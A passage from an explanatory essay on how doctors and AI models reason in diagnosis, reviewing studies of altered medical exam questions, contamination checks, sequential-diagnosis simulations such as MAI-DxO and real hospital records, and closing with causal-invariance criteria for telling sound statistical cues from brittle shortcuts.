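The estimate could also be too low, because the altered questions test exam technique as well as medicine. On an ordinary question, one of the options is always right, so a candidate only has to find the best one. On an altered question, the candidate has to decide that even the best remaining option isn't good enough. If the patient needs only reassurance and that option is gone, a harmless blood test could be considered either wrong or just second best. A candidate who has practised on thousands of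 ordinary questions has good reason to pick it.

No doctors took the altered questions, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped. The closest human comparison comes from Leeds, where the senior surgeons correctly diagnosed only one of the eight patients whose conditions weren't on the program's list. The surgeons' task was harder, since they had to name the disease instead of just rejecting the usual candidates, but their result suggests that doctors also struggle when the answer isn't one of the usual ones.

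### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models and made a bigger change to the questions, removing the answer options altogether. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the official one. Across three question sets, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best in both formats, but its accuracy still fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. Two versions of MedGemma, which Google trained specifically for medicine, dropped the most, by 40 and 38 points.

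Doctors in a clinic don't have four options to choose from, so accuracy without options is arguably more relevant. But some exam questions make little sense without them. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which has many correct answers if no options are listed. Removing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions that often test a single fact, and 29 points on MedQA, whose questions describe patients. Doctors didn't take this version either, and people also usually find it harder to recall an answer than to recognize one.

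The official answers also contain mistakes. All 12 models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions in the full study, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 official answers and judged 65 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A model can therefore lose marks despite reasoning well, although removing the doubtful questions barely changed the ranking.

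### Whether the models had seen the questions

*Contamination* means that test questions were in a model's training data. It would undermine exam scores more simply than a shortcut does, because the model could reproduce a memorised answer. Contamination is a reasonable worry because MedQA and similar question sets are public and many websites copy them. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

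Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they came from. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote a question testing the same point as the original 26.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 25.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, at 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. When the questions were asked without options, they correctly answered 62.9% and 48.4%, respectively.

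These gaps may have little to do with memorization. If the answer options are four heart drugs, much of the question can be inferred from them, and an easy question is probably easier both to answer and to guess. Of 120 successful reconstructions inspected, 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and none contained a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, the models received the first half of a question and tried to complete it word for word. Near-exact completions were rare, and telling the models which question set it came from made almost no difference (10 of 2,160 with that hint and 4 without it).

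The models may still have learned from paraphrases or discussions of the questions, which these checks could miss. But even if memorization explained every correct answer to a reconstructed question, it would account for at most about a quarter of all questions for any model. Most of the score must come from something else, possibly medical knowledge or familiarity with how exam writers construct a case. Such familiarity is not contamination, but relying on it could still fail with a real patient.

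Removing the answer options also increased the larger model's average lead over a smaller one from the same developer, from 10.1 points to 13.4. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple-choice scores make small models look closer to large ones than they are. But many of the larger models were also newer. The gap between GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, which OpenAI released in the same month, barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.9. The gap between Qwen's 9B and 35B models did widen, from about 2 points to 8, but only the smaller one had its reasoning mode switched on for the multiple-choice questions.

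The larger models' lead doesn't seem to come from better memory of the tests. Of the questions that only the larger models got right, they reconstructed a smaller share than they did of all the questions.

Exam scores would be an imperfect guide to clinical work even without contamination. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared exam-style scores with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found only a moderate correlation (0.59).

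### Questions written to mislead

Another approach is to write new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 of these for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. The questions were meant to produce the *Einstellung* effect, in which a habitual way of solving problems prevents people from seeing a better one.

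One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. In other questions, a laboratory value lies just past a familiar cut-off that doesn't apply in that context. About half of the questions include an option to seek more information, which is correct when the case description doesn't yet justify any action.

Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. GPT-4o and the Claude, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models did worse, and the medical models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to zero because their answers drifted off topic. In one case about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

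The models were also overconfident. Kim and colleagues gave each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. The models often repeated the same wrong answer.

Doctors also took these questions, which makes the comparison more informative than one with models alone. They missed a third of them, so falling for a familiar pattern can't by itself show that someone doesn't reason. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on eight. It shared some weaknesses with the doctors and also had some of its own.

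Kim and colleagues designed the questions to defeat language models, so the 14-point gap between the doctors and DeepSeek-R1 doesn't indicate how the two would compare on ordinary patients. They acknowledge that such cases are unlikely in practice. They also had no matching set of unaltered questions, so they couldn't tell how much the misleading pattern lowered anyone's score, or whether it lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'.

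That study tested models available around the end of 2024. Warner and colleagues later ran the same questions on 61 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models averaged 36.8%, but many were small, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best ones did.

Warner and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answer options. This is a cleaner test than replacing an answer, because it changes neither the medicine nor the difficulty. Grok 4's score on Kim and colleagues' questions varied by 11 points between runs with different orders, but by only 2 when the order stayed the same. The figures were 5 and 3 for GPT-5.1, and 5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4's answers evidently depended on the order of the options, which is irrelevant to the medicine. The other two models' differences are small enough that they could be partly due to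 chance.

### How far a new fact should move a diagnosis

*Script concordance testing*, which medical schools have used for decades, takes its name from illness scripts. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis, test or treatment, and then adds a fact. The examinee rates how the fact changes the proposal, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The rating is roughly a likelihood ratio in words, with 0 corresponding to a ratio of 1.

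The test is scored against the answers of a panel of experts who take it first, since no answer is officially correct. In the usual method, an answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the proposed diagnosis is migraine and the new fact is a fever. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, the answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. The average member of that panel would score 77%, so a score on such a test should not be judged as if every competent doctor would get 100%.

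Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. As their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, explains, they compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). The preprint tested four models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The published version covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the scores of five:

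| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose extreme answers too often and often changed their estimate when the new fact should have made no difference. According to ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025), the models tended to find a reason why an irrelevant fact mattered instead of dismissing it. Irrelevant details influence doctors too, as the banker's electrocardiogram showed, but experienced doctors ignored them more reliably on these questions.

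PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible about uncertainty. Reasoning models overused strong answers, and two of them, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

One objection to scoring against a panel is that experts can agree and be wrong. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey, for example, greatly overrated a positive exercise stress test. A panel of those practitioners would probably give full marks for "much more likely", and a model that correctly used the published likelihood ratio would lose marks. Attending physicians may also have an advantage because they had the same kind of training as the panel. The defence is that nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for most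 combinations of patient and finding, so expert opinion is often the best standard available.

The scale also has no fixed units, so one person may use "much less likely" for halving the odds and another for dividing them by ten. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence could therefore reflect how they interpreted the labels. That can't explain why they failed to choose 0 for irrelevant facts, because "no change" means the same to everyone. This makes the finding about irrelevant facts the more convincing of the two, as long as the panels were right about which facts were irrelevant.

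### Cases revealed in stages

Single questions test one step of a diagnosis, but Rao, Esmail, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole cases in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, they gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases between January and December 2025, revealing each case in stages. The models included Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two versions of Gemini 3.0. Medical students graded the answers against the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference.

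The models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, according to Technology Networks. They did poorly at the *differential diagnosis*, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. Rao and colleagues conclude that models are not ready for unsupervised use. However, they disabled reasoning modes where possible and found that reasoning-optimized models had an advantage, so the scores may understate what some of the models can do in normal use.

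The study's overall score needs some care. HealthDay (2026) explains that it is the area of a polygon whose five corners represent accuracy in differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and other clinical reasoning. If $r_1, \dots, r_5$ are the five accuracies and the area is divided by its largest possible value, the score is:

$$\frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

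A model with 88% accuracy in every area would score 0.88 × 0.88, or 77%. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the top score of 78% and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. A model equally accurate in all five areas would need about 88% accuracy to score 78%, and about 80% to score 64%. Rao and colleagues report that their score separates the models better than raw accuracy does, but multiplying accuracies together would spread the models out in any case.

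A model can give a poor differential and then a correct final diagnosis because the two tasks differ. Early in a case, many lists are reasonable, and a grader who compares them with one reference list will mark some sensible answers down. The grades compare the models with the manual, so they don't show whether doctors would have produced better lists from the same few facts. In a study that epocrates summarizes, o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

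If the early lists were poor, the high final accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. The cases supplied the later findings whether or not the model had thought of the disease they pointed to. In a clinic, somebody has to order the test that produces such a finding. The 1982 study of general practitioners found that doctors who left the right diagnosis out of their first hypotheses usually missed it.

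## Language models on complete diagnostic work-ups

To test whether a model would look for the decisive finding, researchers have to withhold it until the model requests it. Microsoft researchers did this in *Sequential diagnosis with language models*, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Their system, MAI-DxO, starts with questions about the patient's history and physical examination, chooses tests based on the answers, and then decides whether it needs more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

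### How a simulated work-up runs

The simulation described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all from a long-running series in which an expert reasons aloud through a puzzling case.

The doctor or model first reads a short summary. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. They can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the real doctors hadn't needed that test.

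Each visit to a physician costs $300. Software prices each test by matching the request to an American billing code and looking up what one large health system charged in 2023. When the doctor or model gives a final diagnosis, another language model compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, so a slightly incomplete answer can pass.

### Accuracy and cost

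The preprint's best-known figures are 80% for MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model, 85.5% for a version set up for maximum accuracy, and 20% for a group of 21 physicians who could not look anything up.

The *Science* paper mainly used GPT-5, and some physicians in the study could consult reference works and the internet. The table gives the paper's results on the 304 complex cases. The cost of GPT-5 alone comes from Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, and the other results come from Antipov (2026), *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*.

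| Who diagnosed | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 36.1% with references, 22.3% without | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, no budget limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, tighter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, tightest budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

On a second set of 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was correct 80.3% of the time and physicians 46.8%.

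The physicians were generalists, hospital doctors and emergency doctors, and each worked alone. In practice, a doctor with one of the complex cases would call a specialist or discuss it with a team, but the study included neither as a comparison. The physicians gained 14 points from using references. This suggests that they struggled partly because they did not know or recall the rare disease in question, whereas a language model has been trained on text about nearly all such diseases.

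Most of the expensive testing added little accuracy. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO spent $4,128 more per case than under the tightest budget, and its accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points. That is about $115,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. The gain is also only 11 cases out of 304, so chance could account for some of it.

All 15 researchers work for Microsoft and own its shares, and nobody has independently repeated the study. The cases also come from a famous journal, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers set aside the 56 newest cases to limit this problem, but that protection weakens with each newer model. GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and was more likely to have been trained on the cases, scored only 72% on its own, less than GPT-5. That result counts against memory as the main explanation for the models' scores.

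### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO instructs one language model to play five doctors and has no medical knowledge of its own. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes the doctors' jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those whose results would distinguish between the diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor value for money, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

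In one case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered the vitamin C test that confirmed it.

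Patel and colleagues saw specialists make the same kind of mistake. But Microsoft's researchers chose the example, and the average effect of the five roles varied a lot. On the complex cases, the roles added about 4 points to GPT-5's accuracy, about 15 to GPT-5.5's, and more than 22 to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash's. On the emergency cases, they made little or no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. These comparisons switched on all five roles together, so they don't show whether the gains came from arguing against the favoured diagnosis.

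GPT-5 alone was more than twice as accurate as the physicians with references, so most of the lead over them comes from the underlying model rather than the committee.

### Real emergency records

The *New England Journal* cases are polished prose, but Brodeur and colleagues also used the ordinary records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* earlier in 2026. Narang (2026) explains in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that OpenAI's o1-preview and human experts each gave a second opinion at three points: on arrival, at first contact with a physician, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two doctors graded the opinions without knowing which came from the model.

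The o1-preview model did as well as the physicians or better at every stage, and its lead was largest when the patient arrived and the record contained the least information. No physician had ordered anything by then, so the model can't have inferred doctors' suspicions from their orders, as the Epic Sepsis Model did.

The result is compatible with Rao and colleagues' finding that models do worst early in a case, because only Brodeur and colleagues compared models with doctors. A model can miss a good deal when a patient arrives and still miss less than a doctor does. M3 Global Research, which covers both studies, describes the weakness that Rao and colleagues found as a tendency to settle on one diagnosis too soon.

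Together these studies establish three things that exam scores can't. The models produced a diagnosis without a list of options. In Microsoft's simulation they also had to think of a disease before they could obtain the evidence for it, so recognizing it from a full set of findings was not enough. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases show that the ability doesn't depend on somebody having rewritten the record as a neat story. A model that had only learned how exam writers construct questions should have failed on those cases, as some models did when researchers altered exam questions.

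### Ten models and a Johannesburg hospital

For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 539 inpatients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The records included scans, laboratory results and notes. Pairs of senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of the patients before looking at what ward staff had written. Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI then diagnosed the same patients.

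All ten models scored higher on average than the ward's diagnoses. GPT-5.1 scored highest, and the ward's diagnoses were better than its diagnoses in at most 18% of cases. GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of the top score at a cost of about two cents per patient.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ward doctors. They wrote their notes to look after patients, often without a list of alternative diagnoses, yet such a list made up a fifth of the combined score. They also worked under the pressure of a busy hospital, while the specialists who set the standard had the finished record. Bassett and colleagues picked more than half of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed, although the ward doctors also came last on the cases selected mostly at random. The models also benefited because their averages left out patients for whom they returned no answer. The two Claude models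 returned an answer for only about 65% of patients, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images.

### What a correlation of 0.85 can show

Bassett and colleagues also scored each model's written reasoning and found that these scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores for diagnosis. They argue that this counts against superficial pattern matching, because models that only matched patterns would often give good diagnoses with poor reasoning.

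But the same model wrote both the diagnosis and the reasoning. A model could pick a disease purely by resemblance and then write the textbook case for it. Its explanation would score high when the disease was right, because it would name the right mechanism and signs, and low when the disease was wrong. The diagnosis and reasoning scores would then correlate almost perfectly, even though the reasoning played no part in the choice. A model that did reason its way to the diagnosis would produce the same correlation, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1.

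The scoring makes matters worse. Three language models marked nearly all of the answers, each marking the diagnosis and the reasoning together. They were given the specialists' diagnosis but not the patient's record or the specialists' reasoning, so an explanation that cited a raised white cell count could have scored well even if the patient's count was normal. Their marks for reasoning agreed moderately well with those of specialists who had seen the record (a correlation of 0.66), so the marks were not arbitrary. But those specialists had also judged the diagnosis and the reasoning together.

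The useful cases are the exceptions, where a right diagnosis is badly reasoned or a wrong one is well reasoned. Graders could look for these by checking each explanation against the record with the diagnosis hidden. A stronger test would be to change one decisive finding in the record and check whether the diagnosis and explanation both change as they should.

None of this shows that the models were matching superficially. Their performance on untidy records from a hospital in another country is better evidence against a brittle shortcut than the correlation is.

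### What finished cases leave out

Journals publish cases because they are puzzling, so rare diseases are far more common in the *New England Journal* than among ordinary patients. In a made-up example, a rare disease accounts for 1 in 11 published cases with a certain complaint but only 1 in 10,000 ordinary patients with it. Findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 50 then make the disease 83% probable in the journal and 0.5% probable in the clinic. A system that readily suggests scurvy will do well on the journal's cases but might order many unnecessary vitamin C tests elsewhere.

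Doctors have the opposite problem, because they have learned from years of ordinary patients to expect ordinary diseases. This may explain part of their poor performance on the journal's cases, but it can't explain all of it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the emergency set as more typical, and the physicians still trailed by more than 30 points on that set.

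Every patient in the complex set had a disease, so accuracy on that set is a kind of sensitivity. It does not measure how often a system would diagnose a disease in someone whose headache or tiredness will pass on its own. Such patients make up a large share of general practice, and a false alarm can lead to further tests that do harm.

By the time a record is finished, clinicians have also done much of the diagnosing. Somebody noticed the weak leg, decided to record it and described it in words that suggest a cause. Bassett and colleagues left out patients who hadn't had the essential test for their suspected condition, such as a brain scan for stroke, so a patient whose doctors never suspected a stroke was less likely to be included. The models' scores rose by about 6% when they received the radiologist's report as well as the images. Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on the o1-preview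 study, told Narang that models are very good with information that a doctor has curated or that a patient tells them, but not at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling other people.

Microsoft's simulation goes further than the others in making the model request information, but its gatekeeper answers accurately and in medical language, while real patients forget things and misunderstand questions. The gatekeeper's invented results also reflect a language model's predictions for that disease, which may be easier for another language model to interpret than a real patient's results.

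The studies also cover a narrow range of settings. The *New England Journal* series comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, in the same city as the emergency department in the o1-preview study. Johannesburg is a real change of environment, and the models' success there is encouraging. But Bassett and colleagues report on one hospital over eight months, so their results can't show how the models would perform if a new disease appeared or doctors changed how they keep records.

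### Trials with patients who have not yet been diagnosed

A prospective study enrols patients before anyone knows their diagnoses, which removes several of these problems. Google has completed one at a primary care clinic with AMIE, a conversational medical system. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced its publication on 8 October 2026. AMIE took the medical histories of 98 patients by text while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

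None of the 98 patients' conversations had to be stopped, but with so few patients this is only mildly reassuring. If a fraction $p$ of conversations would need stopping, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{98}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 3%. A clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year could therefore have up to 300 that needed stopping. The study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, adds that the doctors wrote better treatment plans than AMIE did.

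Microsoft plans a larger study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but hasn't given a start date. Patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those doctors reach independently. The patients will have the hospital's usual mix of serious and trivial complaints, and nobody will have written up their cases first. But the asthma model's predictions were also accurate as long as doctors ignored them, and because doctors in this study will treat everyone as usual, it can't show what would happen to patients if doctors followed the system's advice.

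## What separates sound statistical reasoning from a brittle shortcut

The table compares eight cases in which a doctor or a program relied on a regularity learned from past patients. The X-ray models have two rows because they used two very different cues. The sepsis model's row is next to the asthma model's because both models learned from what doctors had done.

| Case | Cue | Why it worked | What changed | Could the reasoner notice? | Harm |
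|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness scripts | Fit with a disease's usual pattern | A disease looks similar in most patients | An atypical patient | Usually if the mismatch was gross, less reliably if it was slight | Missed diagnoses |
| Banker's ECG | Resemblance to a past patient | Similar patients often have the same disease | The resemblance was only in age and job | Probably not | Accuracy of 23% instead of 46%, in an experiment |
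| Leeds program | Frequency of each sign in each disease | Accurate local counts | Other hospitals, doctors and diseases | No | Accuracy of 68% instead of 92% |
| Heart-attack testing | Chest pain, age over 40 | Both are related to risk | Nothing | Rarely, since missed patients may go elsewhere | High-risk patients went untested |
| X-ray models: hospital | Metal letters, image contrast | Pneumonia rates differed between hospitals | A new hospital | No | AUC of 0.82 instead of 0.93 |
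| X-ray models: treatment | Chest drains | Doctors had already treated most patients | Patients without a drain | No | AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.94 |
| Asthma model | History of asthma | Prompt, intensive care | The model's use would have changed the care | No, but people who read the rule did | None, because nobody used it on patients |
| Sepsis model | Doctors' orders | Doctors already suspected sepsis | Predictions made before any order | No | Few useful early warnings |
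| Altered exam questions | Partly the list of options | The right answer was always listed | "None of the other answers" became correct | Sometimes | Scores fell by 9 to 38 points |
| Complete work-ups | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Untidy records, another country | Partly, by asking for more tests | Nobody has measured false alarms |

The emergency doctors' errors differ from the others because they occurred with the same kind of patients the doctors saw every day. Chest pain is a good cue for a heart attack, but the doctors gave it too much weight. Their judgement was poor but not brittle. The four criteria below concern which cues deserve trust, so a reasoner can satisfy all of them and still get the weights wrong.

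### A causal tie to the disease

Unlike a shortcut, a sound cue seems to have a causal connection to the disease. Pneumonia causes fever, for example, but not the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* why such a connection should make a cue more dependable. They distinguish between *causal prediction*, which infers an effect from its cause, and *anticausal prediction*, which infers a cause from its effect. Recognizing a handwritten 7 is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 caused the image. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is also anticausal. Illness scripts contain both kinds of cue, because some enabling conditions cause the disease and the consequences are its effects.

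Schölkopf and colleagues assume that how a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. Pneumonia presumably produces a cough in the same way whether 1% or 30% of a clinic's patients have it. If so, $P(\text{cough} \mid \text{pneumonia})$ stays the same when the base rate changes, while $P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{cough})$, which the doctor wants to know, changes with it. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the stable probability first and then calculating the other with Bayes' rule. The Leeds program worked this way, which is why adjusting for a new base rate was the easy part of moving it elsewhere.

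The assumption fails when the same thing changes both the base rate and the symptom. Age does this in migraine, which is rarer in children and also looks different in them. The assumption also fails when patients reach the hospital because they have the symptom, as when family doctors refer only people with tenderness. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer causing a certain symptom in two populations with different skin tones, where the symptom's relation to the cancer may differ between them. The mechanism can also include a doctor's judgment. An inflamed appendix makes the belly muscles tense, but a doctor has to decide whether to write "guarding".

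Two cues in the table pose a more serious problem for this criterion. A chest drain is an effect of a collapsed lung, and an order for antibiotics is often an effect of sepsis. Both cues are causally tied to the disease, yet both failed for the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Some useful cues have no direct causal link to what they predict. Being over 40 and male doesn't itself cause heart attacks, as Schmidt and Boshuizen pointed out, but it belongs in a doctor's script. Bell and Wang (2024) give a non-medical example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Bright nights coincide with large tides because the phase of the moon affects both. Moonlight doesn't move the sea, but it would predict the tides fairly well for as long as the moon stays in orbit.

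In statistics, a *spurious* correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers about spurious correlations and found that only 12 used that definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation doesn't generalize to new data. Others objected that it was irrelevant to the task, that it was harmful, or that a human wouldn't use it. The last objection wouldn't apply to the residents who remembered the banker, because humans do use that sort of correlation.

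A causal tie is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a cue to keep working, but it can't be what separates sound reasoning from a brittle shortcut. Checking for one is also hard with the language models, because nobody knows which cues they used.

### A relation that holds where it needs to

The second proposal is to require the stability directly. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give it a precise form. Let $S$ be a set of cues and $Y$ the outcome. The set is *invariant* if, for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$,

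$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S)$$

In words, patients with the same values of those cues have the same probability of the outcome in every environment. Peters and colleagues show that the complete set of the outcome's direct causes has this property, as long as differences between environments don't directly affect the outcome. A set that leaves out some of those causes may not have it.

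For symptoms, the equation is too strict. It fails whenever the base rate changes, so one-sided pain would fail it merely because migraine is more common in some headache clinics than in others. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, avoid the problem by comparing only environments with the same base rate. They ask that a model's output stay the same if an irrelevant feature, such as the scanner, had been different and everything else had stayed as it was:

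$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

Here $X(z)$ is the image a patient would have had with scanner $z$, and $f$ is the model. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways an irrelevant feature can come to predict the outcome. The feature and the outcome may share a common cause, or how cases were selected may have linked them. Either link can differ between settings while the biology stays the same.

In a made-up example, 30% of patients with a cough at each of two hospitals, A and B, have pneumonia. A certain shadow in the lung appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 6 at both hospitals. Hospital A uses its portable scanner for patients too ill to walk, who make up 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so use of the portable scanner also has a likelihood ratio of 6 there. At hospital A, either cue alone raises the odds of pneumonia from 0.43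 (0.3 / 0.7) to 2.57, a probability of 72%.

Hospital B uses its portable scanner whenever the main one is busy, which happens for a quarter of patients whatever their illness. Use of the portable scanner therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a patient scanned with it still has a 30% probability of pneumonia. A model trained at hospital A gives the same patient a probability of 72%. The last row of the table below assumes that the shadow and the scanner are independent given the disease.

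| What is known about the patient | Model trained at A | Correct at A | Correct at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow in the lung | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Portable scanner | 72% | 72% | 30% |
| Main scanner | 16% | 16% | 30% |
| Shadow and portable scanner | 94% | 94% | 72% |

Those two likelihood ratios are identical at hospital A, so analyzing them there can't show which cue to trust. Correcting for the base rate doesn't help either, since it is 30% at both hospitals. Checking the model's average prediction at hospital B would also miss the problem. If the model used only the scanner, it would give 72% to a quarter of the patients and 16% to the rest, so its average prediction would exactly match the 30% base rate.

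Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the scanner can test for this using only data from hospital A. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the disease causes the cues, a model that ignores the scanner must give the same distribution of scores on both machines among patients with pneumonia, and also among those without it. The model from hospital A would fail this test, but a good model might fail too if patients who are too ill to walk also have larger shadows. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove a model ignores the scanner either.

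By this second criterion, the metal letters and the banker's job are shortcuts, and the wording of "guarding" is an unstable part of an otherwise sound method. The language models also earn some credit for working in Johannesburg, even if nobody knows which cues they used. The drains and the asthma rule are harder to judge, because both relations would probably hold in every hospital on a researcher's list. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns that, in images generally, spurious features can be stable across every training environment, so an invariant feature is not necessarily a useful one.

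One could argue that the list of environments should have included patients nobody has treated yet. That works well for the drains, because such patients exist and a radiologist found them in the test set. For asthma, the missing environment is a hospital that sends patients with asthma home because of the model. That environment doesn't exist until somebody uses the model, so its data would come too late to check the model before use.

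### Noticing a poor fit

Expert physicians sometimes abandon a script when the patient doesn't match it. The kidney specialists turned to physiology for very hard cases and did well. Perhaps soundness depends more on what the reasoner does when a cue stops working than on the cue itself.

The cases give this only limited support. Doctors noticed flat contradictions, but so did students. The senior surgeons at Leeds did little better than the program on conditions missing from its list. The residents who were thinking of the banker had no way to notice, if Norman is right that they weren't aware of the resemblance.

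A reasoner looking at one patient can recognize an unfamiliar cue or an odd combination of cues, such as a one-sided headache with a fever. But if the cues are familiar and only their relation to the disease has changed, nothing about the patient looks unusual, even to a skilled reasoner. For example, an image from the portable scanner at hospital B could be identical to one from hospital A, and a pneumonia patient with asthma is an ordinary sight.

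Counting findings across many patients can reveal a change that a single patient can't. At hospital A, 46% of patients scanned with the portable machine have the lung shadow, because so many of them have pneumonia. At hospital B, only 25% do. A person who kept count would see that something had changed before learning any final diagnosis, though not necessarily what. Doctors rarely keep such counts, but a program easily could.

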